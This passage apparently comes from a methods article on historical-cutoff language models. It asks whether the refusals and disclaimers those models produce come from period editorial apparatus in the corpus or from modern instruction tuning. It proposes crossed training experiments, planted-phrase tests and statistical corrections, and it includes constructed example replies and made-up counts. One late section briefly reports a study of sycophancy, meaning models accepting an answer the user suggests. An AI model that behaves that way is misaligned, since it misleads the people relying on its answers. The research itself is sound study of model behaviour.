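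| "I must decline to repeat those verses, but I can offer you others by the same hand." | Constructed, as a chat model's reply | Refusal, possibly in a period style |
| "What follows reflects the prejudices of its day." The requested essay comes next. | Constructed, as a chat model's reply | Undecided |

The sentence about talkie is an editorial disclaimer, even though it contains "outputs" and "users", which are typical of writing about AI. Levine and colleagues wrote it to prepare the public for the model, much as a publisher prepares readers for a novel, and it contains no refusal. Someone searching for AI vocabulary could easily mistake it for a chatbot's statement about itself.

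The reply about the verses meets all four tests for a refusal. It offers other verses instead, and modern chatbots often offer such alternatives, but this could also be old-fashioned courtesy. The instruction data for talkie drew on letter-writing manuals, including *The New Century Standard Letter-Writer* (1900), and such manuals typically had sample letters for turning down an invitation or a marriage proposal. A language model that learned from them might open a reply with a polite first-person refusal without having copied a chatbot.

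The sentence about the prejudices of its day is the hardest to classify. It has no "I" or "you", it sounds like a preface, and the essay follows it. These features fit both an editor's note that the model memorized in pretraining and a partial refusal, in which a tuned model supplies the essay but adds its own caution. The sentence's position at the start doesn't distinguish them, because a chat model would begin with it in either case.

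### When an AI writes as an editor

Recent reissues of old books may contain introductions written by a chatbot. Amazon's self-publishing service rejects plain copies of classics that are already free in its store but accepts copies with added annotations or illustrations, so publishers have a reason to generate such material cheaply. All four tests would classify a chatbot's introduction as editorial, because it would be in the front matter, refer to "this edition", sound scholarly and come before the full text.

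That answer correctly explains how the wording reached the model but misidentifies who wrote it. Someone who recognised a chatbot's style in the output could wrongly blame the instruction data, although the model learned the introduction in pretraining, like any other preface.

A chatbot's opening remark occasionally gets into print too. In 2024 readers noticed that the introduction to a paper on lithium batteries in the journal *Surfaces and Interfaces* began "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic". A similar slip in a reissued novel would put a chatbot's conversational wording in the front matter, where readers expect only an editor's.

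A chatbot can also imitate an editor of the past. According to Underwood and colleagues, when GPT-6 writes a text for 1884, an automatic judge usually dates it to within four years of that year. Estimating the date of a preface in a model's instruction data would therefore probably not reveal that a chatbot wrote it. But GPT-6 and similar models still exaggerate the features of old prose that differ most from present-day norms. Characters in their novels say "thee" and "thou" where the context doesn't call for it, and women are too pious. An imitated preface of 1884 might likewise be too solemn or too concerned with decency, although Underwood and colleagues don't report on prefaces.

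In earlier experiments, some models produced recognizably modern phrases such as "I am not familiar with *x* as of 1914". A writer living in 1914 would have no reason to add the year. Without it, the sentence would be much harder to judge. von Recum and colleagues count replies that decline for lack of later knowledge as one kind of refusal. But if a model with a 1913 cutoff were asked about television and replied "I have heard of no such apparatus", the answer would be accurate, and someone of the period could have given it too. A program that counted refusals might include this reply, but it would be a mistake to treat it as modern wording.

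### Disclaimers from the period itself

Editors warned readers and cut passages long before language models existed. The title page of the Bowdlers' enlarged *Family Shakspeare* of 1818 states that "nothing is added to the original text" and that the edition omits words that "cannot with propriety be read aloud in a family". Thomas Bowdler explains his aims in the first person, and in a note on *Othello* he advises anyone who still finds the play unsuitable for family reading to move it "from the parlour to the cabinet".

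A reader who relied on grammatical person could mistake Bowdler's advice on *Othello* for an assistant's refusal, because it uses "I", makes a recommendation and expresses concern about harmful content. The preface introduces Shakespeare's plays but also states that some of the text is missing. The tests in the table rely on an editor supplying the text and an assistant withholding it, but Bowdler does some of both.

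Other editors and translators did much the same:

- Bowdler's edition of Gibbon's *Decline and Fall*, which appeared in 1826 after his death, advertises the omission of passages "of an irreligious or immoral tendency".
- Charles and Mary Lamb, in the preface to *Tales from Shakespeare* (1807), ask boys who read Shakespeare to their sisters to choose "what is proper for a young sister's ear".
- Edward William Lane, who translated the *Thousand and One Nights* around 1840, writes that he thought it right to omit tales that were uninteresting or "on any account objectionable".
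- Walter Ker, in his Latin and English edition of Martial (1919), gives Italian versions of some obscene epigrams where readers would expect English ones.

All of these are legitimate training text for a model with a 1930 cutoff. If the model were asked to translate one of Martial's ruder epigrams and replied that the poem was unfit for English, it might well be following Ker. A researcher who removed that reply as leakage would be discarding evidence about the period, which the model was built to preserve. Of the four, only Ker's edition would be too late for a model with a 1913 cutoff.

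The reason for the caution is often more informative than its grammar, because older editors worried mostly about indecency and irreligion, while recent publishers worry more about racism. If a model with a 1913 cutoff apologised for a book's racial attitudes, that would be stronger evidence of a modern source than an apology for the book's indecency. It would not be proof, since critics of slavery and empire were also publishing in the nineteenth century.

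First-person refusals are also old. In Herman Melville's *Bartleby, the Scrivener* (1853), a lawyer asks a clerk to help check a document, and the clerk replies, "I would prefer not to". Li and colleagues would presumably classify this as an implicit refusal, because it expresses reluctance without directly negating the action. The clerk speaks as "I", answers a request, puts the refusal first, uses conversational language and withholds what the lawyer wants, so his reply counts as an assistant's refusal by all four tests.

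### Research on recognising refusals

People find it easier to agree that a reply is a refusal than to agree on the reason for it. Von Recum and colleagues collected 8,650 refusals from public training data and sorted them into 16 overlapping categories. Four people then independently labelled 501 of the refusals, chosen to include unusual cases. All four agreed on a single category only 27 percent of the time, partly because many refusals gave no clear reason. Von Recum and colleagues considered a category for ethical considerations but dropped it because ethical remarks accompanied so many other kinds of refusal.

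A program can find many refusals by searching for stock phrases. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* took its phrases from the replies that each model repeated most often, after a manual check of which ones were refusals. Searching for these phrases classified about 72 percent of all responses as full refusals, and a language model then sorted the rest. A list made from modern chatbots would probably work less well on a historical model, which might word its refusals in the language of 1900.

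Li and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to apply their categories at scale. Its labels matched people's 95 percent of the time on whether a reply complied, but only 81 percent on whether it suggested a morally better course of action. Judging a cautious sentence in old-fashioned prose is more like the second task.

These studies compare refusals with other replies by modern chatbots, not with publishers' notes, and the page classifier for the Harvard books doesn't cover refusals. The tests of person, position, register and effect are reasonable proposals, but no published study appears to have tried them on a historical model, so their error rates there are unknown.

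### Why 126 to 1 is too confident

Combining several features into one strong result can go wrong, as the following made-up numbers illustrate. Suppose someone has collected 100 refusals and 100 editorial disclaimers from the output of various base and chat models, and knows the source of each.

| Feature | Refusals out of 100 | Disclaimers out of 100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person address | 84 | 6 | 14 to 1 |
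| Opens a reply | 90 | 10 | 9 to 1 |
| Both | 81 | 3 | 27 to 1 |

Each ratio is a likelihood ratio, which compares how common a feature is in the two kinds of text. Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if the features are independent within each kind of text. If they were, a passage with both features would favour a refusal by 14 × 9, or 126 to 1, and 6 percent of 10 percent of the disclaimers, or 0.6 in 100, would have both. In the table, 3 in 100 disclaimers have both, five times as many, which reduces the ratio to 27 to 1.

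The correct formula takes the second feature only among passages that already have the first:

$$\frac{P(O, A \mid R)}{P(O, A \mid D)} = \frac{P(O \mid R)}{P(O \mid D)} \times \frac{P(A \mid O, R)}{P(A \mid O, D)}$$

Here *O* means that the passage opens a reply, *A* that it uses first-person address, *R* that it is a refusal and *D* that it is a disclaimer. The first ratio on the right is 9, because 90 refusals and 10 disclaimers open a reply. Of these, 81 refusals (90 percent) and 3 disclaimers (30 percent) use first-person address, so the second ratio is 3. The product is 9 × 3 = 27.

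A disclaimer's placement and voice are correlated because the chat format affects both. A base model tends to produce a disclaimer within a longer document, in an editor's impersonal style. A chat model writes everything as a reply and has learned to use "I" and "you", so it may reword a memorized disclaimer to include them.

The result is weaker still if the suspicious passage comes from a chat model. A short output from a chat model opens a reply whether it is a refusal or a disclaimer, so its position doesn't help distinguish them. The ratio for position falls from 9 to 1, leaving only the 3 to 1 from first-person address.

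The conclusion also depends on how likely each source was before anyone looked at the wording. Suppose the model's makers trained it on many recent reissues and took its instruction data from period books, so that a disclaimer initially seems four times as likely as a refusal. Multiplying those odds of 1 to 4 by each likelihood ratio gives:

| Likelihood ratio | Resulting odds of a refusal | Probability of a refusal |
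|---|---|---|
| 126 to 1, multiplying as if independent | 31.5 to 1 | 97% |
| 27 to 1, allowing for correlation | 6.75 to 1 | 87% |
| 3 to 1, for a chat model | 0.75 to 1 | 43% |

With the same passage and starting odds, the probability falls from near certainty to slightly below 50%. Adding a third ratio for register would probably make the estimate somewhat overconfident again, because register partly depends on the same pronouns.

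Even the corrected figures compare only two sources. They do not account for the model learning the sentence from a period author such as Bowdler or Melville, or for an AI system inserting a refusal while transcribing a page. The wording of a passage can help decide which source to investigate first, but it cannot prove where the passage came from.

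## Experiments that show which training stage is responsible

Tuning makes it much easier to get a model to produce what it learned in pretraining. This limits the experiment most people would try first, which is to give the same prompts to a base model and its tuned version. If only the tuned version produces the suspicious sentence, the sentence could still come from pretraining.

### Comparing a base model with its tuned version

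The event benchmark by Luo and colleagues shows how large this effect can be. Its strict standard requires the correct year of an event and a correct detail not given in the question, while the lenient standard does not require the year.

| Model | Strict recall of events before the cutoff | Lenient leakage of events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930, base | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| talkie-1930, tuned | 34.5% | 0.9% |
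| TypewriterLM, base | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, tuned on the larger instruction set | 6.2% | 0.6% |
| TypewriterLM, tuned on the smaller instruction set | 3.6% | 0.3% |

talkie went from about 21 of 719 earlier events to about 248. Its instruction data drew partly on old encyclopedias, which may have taught it a few of them, but most of the gain presumably came from learning to answer a question at all. TypewriterLM improved too, although its tuned versions learned from answers restricted to the words of period passages. So a gain of this kind doesn't depend on modern answers.

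talkie's leakage rose much less than its recall over the same step, so there is little sign that post-training taught it later facts. TypewriterLM's leakage amounts to between three and seven events out of 1,168, too few to support a conclusion about either version.

A memorized phrase could behave like these facts. Suppose a base model has learned a publisher's warning from the front of travel books, but produces it only after a title page. The tuned version has learned to answer requests about travel books with text about them, and may well begin with the warning. The warning would then appear in answers to such requests only after tuning, even though it came from the corpus.

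Comparing the base model with the tuned model is more useful when the base model already produces the sentence. If it does so without a hint in the prompt, later tuning cannot be the original source, although it may have made the sentence more frequent.

### The Roosevelt answer

talkie's answer about the US president in 1936 is the best-known leak in a historical model, and it is hard to assign to a stage for the same reason. Levine and colleagues are not even consistent about which model knew the answer. Their caption attributes the knowledge to the 13B model, but in the text they cite the same answer as evidence about an earlier 7B version. They add that the 13B model is "additionally aware" of events around the Second World War, so they probably mean that both versions knew about Roosevelt. In an earlier run of their benchmark, Luo and colleagues also got the tuned 13B model to date the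 New Deal to 1933, a year that was not in the question.

The mistakes in the answer are a small clue to its source. talkie dated the Agricultural Adjustment Act and the Emergency Banking Act to 1935, but both are from 1933. It also gave Roosevelt's time in office as "from 1933 to 1937". He served until 1945, but someone writing in 1936 would have given the dates of his first term. A stray document from the mid-1930s would explain these mistakes better than a modern chatbot would. This fits Levine and colleagues' explanation that the corpus was imperfectly filtered, but it is thin evidence.

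The base model's weights are public, so it would help to test it by having it continue an almanac entry on the laws of 1933, without any chat format. Asking only for the president's name would be a weaker test. Roosevelt had run for vice president in 1920 and was governor of New York by 1929, so a model with a 1930 cutoff could name him by guessing.

Language models can score well by guessing. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) gave models only the date of a quarter and asked whether US economic growth had been above 2 percent. Models whose training data could not have included most of the outcomes still scored as high as 0.64, on a scale where random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The paper therefore compares a suspect model with models whose training data cannot contain the answers, using the same questions. TypewriterLM, which has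 a 1913 cutoff, could serve as the comparison for talkie, and it might well also answer "Roosevelt", referring to Theodore Roosevelt.

### What tests of facts and vocabulary can detect

Bits per byte avoids part of the problem with recall, because the model doesn't have to answer questions. Luo and colleagues divided each model's score on events after its cutoff by its score on earlier events. A ratio above 1 means the model predicted text about the later events less well.

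| Model | Ratio before tuning | Ratio after tuning | Main source of the answers in tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | 1.41 | 1.42 | Period reference books, then replies selected with modern AI |
| TypewriterLM | 1.30 | 1.32 and 1.30 | Period passages |
| GPT-1900 | 1.40 | 1.42 | Modern language models |

Tuning hardly changed the ratios, which is fair evidence that it added little knowledge of later events. But GPT-1900 was trained on answers that modern models generated freely, and its ratio did not change either. Since the ratio barely responds to that much modern prose, it is unlikely to detect an occasional caveat.

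Liu found that probes also missed late text in the corpus of the classical Chinese model. Liu scored how well the model predicted court annals compiled between 1914 and 1927, relative to a modern model, for each year the annals describe. The relative score was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. Four modern general-purpose models showed almost no such rise. Yet the corpus contained thousands of notes by a 1924 editor and other late material, and Liu reports that none of the probes exposed it.

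Kocur came closer to testing wording directly, by comparing later words with period words in matching sentences. The largest Polish model used 0.89 bits per byte for the period words, fewer than either modern comparison model, and 3.95 for the later words, about three times as many as either. The gap of about 3.1 bits per byte is convincing because a model that was simply worse at Polish would have done worse than the modern models on both sets of words.

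Kocur also gave the models eight prompts that a later fact would naturally complete. The largest model put the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669, treating the union as a dynastic one. This model clearly lacks the facts, but a model could lack them and still have memorized a library's warning about old books.

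A disclaimer can pass all these tests because it reports no event and often contains no new words. The position in which a test places a word also matters. One of Kocur's later words was "copyright", which he placed in a full sentence about something on the back of a title page. A model that had learned real copyright notices would give the word a high probability at the start of a line, followed by a year and a name. It might still give the word a low probability in Kocur's sentence, so the test could miss a notice that the model had memorized.

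Counting markers in the model's output is more direct, but Kocur's count of zero in 64 continuations by the largest model leaves room for a fairly high true rate. The highest rate compatible with it at the usual 95 percent level is the value of *p* for which

$$(1-p)^{64} = 0.05$$

This gives about 4.6 percent, or roughly one continuation in 22.

A count of zero markers doesn't prove that the corpus was free of modern wording, because the count also depends on the prompt and the list of markers. When Kocur added a heading that presented the prompts as a Polish newspaper from 1905, Bielik, a model trained on modern Polish, also produced no markers in 64 continuations. papuGaPT2, an older model of modern Polish, produced them in 13 of 64.

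### Crossing the corpus with the tuning

A better experiment varies both training stages. The builder pretrains one base model on a corpus with the apparatus kept and another on the same corpus with the apparatus stripped. The builder then compares six models, or arms: each base model untuned, tuned only on period text, and tuned on a modern chatbot's answers.

Each explanation for a disclaimer predicts a different pattern across the arms. In the table, "yes" means that the disclaimer should appear noticeably often.

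| Explanation | Kept, no tuning | Kept, period tuning | Kept, modern tuning | Stripped, no tuning | Stripped, period tuning | Stripped, modern tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparatus that the base model readily produces | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Apparatus that any tuning makes easier to elicit | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Apparatus that only modern tuning brings out | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
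| Modern tuning by itself | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Warnings written in the period | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Comparing an ordinary base model with its tuned version covers only two arms, no tuning and modern tuning, both with the apparatus kept in the corpus. Three of the explanations predict no disclaimer in the first arm and a disclaimer in the second, so the comparison cannot separate them. Modern tuning after training on the stripped corpus shows whether modern tuning is enough to produce the disclaimer without any apparatus. Period tuning after training on the kept corpus shows whether any training in answering questions would bring the disclaimer out.

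No published experiment appears to have crossed these two factors on a historical model. The closest precedent uses modern models and a different kind of behaviour. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tuned each of two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on two instruction sets. They ran every combination with three random seeds and scored the models on 32 cognitive biases, such as choosing differently when a question presents the same odds as survival or as death.

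The biases depended more on the base model than on the instruction data. Models with the same base had more similar scores across the set of biases than models that shared only their instruction data. But OLMo and T5 differ in design as well as in training text, so the experiment doesn't show that the text alone is responsible. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining the same design on different corpora but rejected this as costly and unrealistic.

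In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied only the pretraining corpus. They pretrained four versions of a 6.9B-parameter model on text with different amounts and kinds of discussion about AI, then gave all four the same post-training. For one version, about 1 percent of the text was invented documents about well-behaved AI systems. Before post-training, that version chose the harmful option in 9 percent of test scenarios, compared with 45 percent for the version trained on ordinary web text. After post-training, with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the figures were 9 and 34 percent.

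Another version, trained with added documents about badly behaved AI, chose the harmful option more often than the ordinary version before post-training, at 51 percent, but less often afterwards. A tuned model's behaviour therefore can't be safely inferred from its base model's. Adding editorial apparatus to a historical corpus could similarly have opposite effects on the base and tuned models. Tice and colleagues used only one post-training recipe, so they could not show whether another would have given the same result.

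Liu tested how the corpus affects historical models by training three 294M-parameter models with the same design and settings on corpora that ended at different dates. Adding later court records reduced the model's relative surprise at later events from 1.33 to 1.16, and the models with and without these records diverged from the 1820s, where the added records begin. The method can therefore detect a known change in the corpus. However, the experiment covers only the corpus stage, because none of the models was tuned. Liu also varied the period the texts cover, not the modern wording added around them.

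Cost is a much smaller obstacle at this size. Each of Liu's small models took about four hours to train on one processor. Kocur's 107M model cost about $24 to train and the 349M model about $67. The crossed design needs only two pretraining runs per seed, because all three forms of tuning can start from the same base model. Three seeds would take six runs, costing roughly $400 at the 349M size, plus the much cheaper tuning. However, such small models may answer requests too poorly to show a chatbot's habits, so anyone who found no effect would have to repeat the experiment with a larger model.

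### Keeping the arms comparable

The corpus stripped of modern wording should be the same length as the one that keeps it. Tice and colleagues replaced the documents they filtered out with others from the remaining corpus, and the builder of a historical model could replace each deleted notice with an equal amount of period text. The period and modern instruction sets should have the same number of examples, with answers of similar length, and training should make the same number of passes over each. Otherwise, a difference attributed to modern wording might come from a larger amount of training.

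Period-only tuning is hard to arrange because even the most careful published instruction sets involved a modern model at some stage. For this experiment, the builder could take questions and answers directly from catechisms and school readers, and use no AI judges. The modern set could keep the same questions but replace the answers with a chatbot's.

A further difficulty is that cleaning always leaves some apparatus behind. The builder can avoid this by planting known wording in otherwise clean text, as Wei and colleagues did with invented biographies. For example, 2,000 files in the kept corpus might open with a warning that a made-up institution, the Pellworth Library, "regrets the sentiments of this volume". The modern instruction data could contain a caveat with a different verb, such as "deplores". If a tuned model later produced the phrase "regrets the sentiments", or named Pellworth,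 the corpus would almost certainly be the source.

A planted warning is a cleaner test than a real one, but it doesn't measure quite the same thing, because real warnings vary in wording and occur in unknown numbers. To find out how many warnings it takes to affect a model, the builder would have to plant several rewordings at more than one frequency.

### Where to place the prompts

The prompts should include both ordinary requests and places where editorial apparatus normally appears. Every arm, including the untuned models, should get the same prompts.

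| Prompt | Wording that would point to the corpus | Wording that would point to modern tuning |
|---|---|---|
| A title page, with nothing after it | A publisher's warning or scanning notice | A remark about the task |
| The last paragraph of a novel | A licence or a transcriber's note | An offer to continue or explain |
| A sentence broken off in mid-chapter | A page watermark | A comment that interrupts the story |
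| A request in chat format | A known disclaimer that names an edition or a library | A refusal, or a caveat addressed to "you" |

The first three prompts should go to the tuned models as plain text, without the markers that normally surround a user's message. If a tuned model still produces a library notice after a title page and nowhere else, the notice most likely comes from the corpus. The chat prompt is awkward for untuned models, which were not trained on that format. They can instead be given the format of a catechism, which may appear in their training data, with "Q." before a question and "A." before its answer.

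Small changes to a prompt can make a model respond like a chatbot without any change in training. A commenter on the 2024 blog post *Base LLMs refuse too* tested Pythia 12B, an untuned model, on harmful requests. When the prompt only labeled the user and the assistant, the model refused 13 percent of the requests. When the prompt also included a sentence describing a helpful and polite assistant, the model refused all of them.

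### How many continuations to collect

A disclaimer that appears in 4 percent of one arm's continuations and 0.5 percent of another's would be an important difference, but a small sample could easily miss it. The usual formula for the number of continuations per arm is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, and *p̄* is their average. The value 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent, and 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80 percent. With rates of 0.04 and 0.005, *n* is about 280. The formula slightly underestimates *n* for rare events, and a common correction raises it to about 335.

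Detecting the difference separately for each of the four kinds of prompt requires 280 × 4 × 6 = 6,720 continuations across the six arms, which a small model can generate with little compute. The prompts should come from different books, because 280 continuations of one title page would mostly measure the effect of that page.

Sampling more continuations from one model gives a better estimate of how that model behaves, but a model from another training run on the same text might behave differently by chance. Itzhak and colleagues therefore repeated their tuning with several seeds. Measuring the effect of the corpus also requires repeating the pretraining.

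Someone also has to decide which continuations contain a disclaimer. Kocur gave five modern language models the same written definition of prejudice and asked them to judge the same 301 continuations. The share they judged prejudiced ranged from 6.3 to 39.9 percent. Disclaimers may be easier to recognise than prejudice, but relying on one AI judge would be unwise. People could label a sample without knowing which arm of the experiment each text came from, and the builder could then check any automatic count against their labels.

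### A constructed example

Suppose a 1913 model with modern tuning often begins its comments on travel books with a warning that readers may find them offensive. Its makers train all six arms and collect 280 replies from each. These made-up counts show how many replies contain the warning:

| | No tuning | Period tuning | Modern tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparatus kept | 3 | 11 | 20 |
| Apparatus stripped | 0 | 1 | 9 |

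Keeping the apparatus and tuning on modern instruction data both add warnings, and neither effect depends much on the other. Keeping the apparatus adds 10 warnings under period tuning and 11 under modern tuning. Using modern instead of period tuning adds 9 warnings with the apparatus kept and 8 with it stripped. If the makers had compared only the original base model and its tuned version, they would have seen an increase from 3 to 20 and probably blamed the instruction data, which would have been about half right.

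According to the table, new instruction data alone would reduce the warnings from 20 to 11, a cleaned corpus alone would reduce them to 9, and both together would reduce them to 1.

If the corpus had no effect, a gap as large as 11 to 1 would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent for 20 to 9 and about 25 percent for 3 to 0. The makers could be fairly sure that the apparatus matters under period tuning, but they would need more replies to measure its effect in the other columns. They would need about twice as many replies per arm to detect a difference of the same size between the apparatus's effects under two kinds of tuning.

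### Comparing the probability of paired phrases

A model can learn a notice well without ever printing it, as Xu and colleagues found with passages that came late in a training window. Probabilities can reveal such learning. The builder writes a disclaimer and a matching period sentence of similar length and difficulty, places both after the same title page, and measures how many bits each model needs for each sentence. The comparison is

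$$\Delta = [b_S(d)-b_S(m)]-[b_K(d)-b_K(m)]$$

where *b* is the number of bits, *d* the disclaimer and *m* the matching sentence. *S* is the model trained on the stripped corpus and *K* the one trained on the kept corpus. Suppose the stripped model needs 38 bits for the disclaimer and 35 for the matching sentence, while the kept model needs 20 and 34. Then Δ is 3 − (−14), or 17 bits. Relative to the matching sentence, the apparatus has made the disclaimer 2¹⁷, or about 131,000, times more probable.

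The matching sentence is necessary because training changes all the probabilities. Tuning TypewriterLM on its smaller instruction set raised its bits per byte on earlier events by more than half, so almost any phrase would get a lower probability afterward. Subtracting the score of a similar phrase removes much of this general shift. Kocur used the same idea when he compared the gap between later and period words across models.

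The builder should repeat the measurement in the middle of a chapter. If the disclaimer is much more probable after a title page than in mid-chapter, and only in the model trained on text that kept it, that model has learned both the wording and its place in a book. The test needs a few dozen pairs of sentences because any single pair may be unusual.

Probabilities and free replies can lead to different conclusions. In the test by Underwood and colleagues, models trained only on historical text did best when judged by the probabilities of set answers, but modern reasoning models did better when they had to write answers freely. A high probability for a disclaimer therefore shows that a model has learned it, but the model's makers need to generate continuations to estimate how often users will see it.

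### Searching and tracing the training data

When a model is too expensive to retrain, the simplest check is to search for the sentence in its corpus, its instruction data and any saved replies from post-training. A match in only one of these is a strong lead, but it doesn't prove that the model learned the sentence there, because the others may contain reworded copies that an exact search would miss.

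Arunkumar and colleagues used exact search to look for passages from the US central bank's statements and minutes in the training corpus of OLMo-2, a modern open model. The latest passages they found dated from November 2022, about a year before the model's stated cutoff. This method requires access to the corpus. Kocur, and Luo and colleagues, have released the training corpora of Wieszcz-XIX and TypewriterLM, so both can be searched.

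Membership tests are meant to detect, from the model alone, whether a text was in its training data. One of them, Min-K%, averages the model's scores for the least expected fifth of a text's tokens, which should be less unexpected if the model was trained on that text. Arunkumar and colleagues found that such scores mainly sorted documents by period and type. Among documents of the same year and type, Min-K% did not separate those in OLMo-2's corpus from the rest. This is a serious weakness for historical models, because the test might wrongly indicate that a 1913 model was trained on an editor's preface from 1920 just because the preface sounds old.

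Influence methods estimate how far a particular training document changed the probability of a sentence. A simple version uses gradients, which give the direction in which training on a text would move the model's parameters:

$$\text{influence of } z \text{ on } s \approx \eta\,\nabla \ell(z)\cdot\nabla \ell(s)$$

Here *z* is the training document, *s* the suspicious sentence, ℓ the model's loss on a text and η the size of a training step. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive and training on the document should have made the sentence more probable. Summing the estimate over several checkpoints saved during training makes it more accurate. Kocur has published three such checkpoints for each Polish model.

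Repeated notices are difficult for these methods. If 5,000 files contain the same licence, removing any one file would hardly change the model, so each file's influence may look negligible. The builder would have to estimate the influence of all the copies as a group. The crossed design avoids this problem by removing the group and training again.

Other researchers compare a model's internal activity before and after tuning. They record this activity on two sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests, and take the difference between the averages as a direction. They can then weaken or strengthen that direction and see whether the behaviour changes. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) applies this method to biases such as accepting an answer that the user suggests. Base models almost never showed these biases in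 their answers but contained a weak form of the direction, which was three to five times as strong in the tuned models.

That result shows that a behaviour may not come entirely from one training stage. A historical base model might similarly learn a faint tendency to warn readers from its corpus, which tuning then makes regular. No one appears to have tried the method on disclaimers in a historical model.

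### Refusals in modern base models

Modern base models refuse some harmful requests, so one could argue that a historical base model could easily learn a chatbot's refusals from its corpus. *Base LLMs refuse too* tested three modern base models on 100 harmful requests each. On average, they refused 48 percent, while their chat versions refused 90 percent. According to the post's summary, both kinds refused only 3 percent of harmless requests. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) also notes that base models refuse some harmful instructions.

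These results are weak evidence about historical models, because modern web text contains chatbot transcripts. Developers also use chatbots to prepare pretraining data. Qwen2.5's developers, for example, used earlier tuned models to filter its data and write some of it. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) deliberately adds made-up dialogues in which an assistant declines harmful requests. A "base" model trained on such text has already seen examples of assistant behavior, so it would be a poor choice for the untuned arm of a crossed experiment.

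LLaMA 1 7B, one of the three models, refused about half of the harmful requests even though its training text was collected before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Its refusals were short and blunt, and it often replied that it did not understand or could not do the task, whereas its chat version gave long moral explanations. In the comments, one of the post's contributors guesses that the base model learned to refuse this way from people online who said they couldn't help because they didn't know how.

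People decline requests in nineteenth-century novels, letters and court records, so a historical base model could refuse without any modern text in its corpus. A bare refusal from the untuned model trained on the stripped corpus was most likely learned from such sources. The makers of a tuned model should therefore look for refusals beyond the untuned model's baseline, and check whether the extra ones have the long explanations and offers of help that chatbots add.
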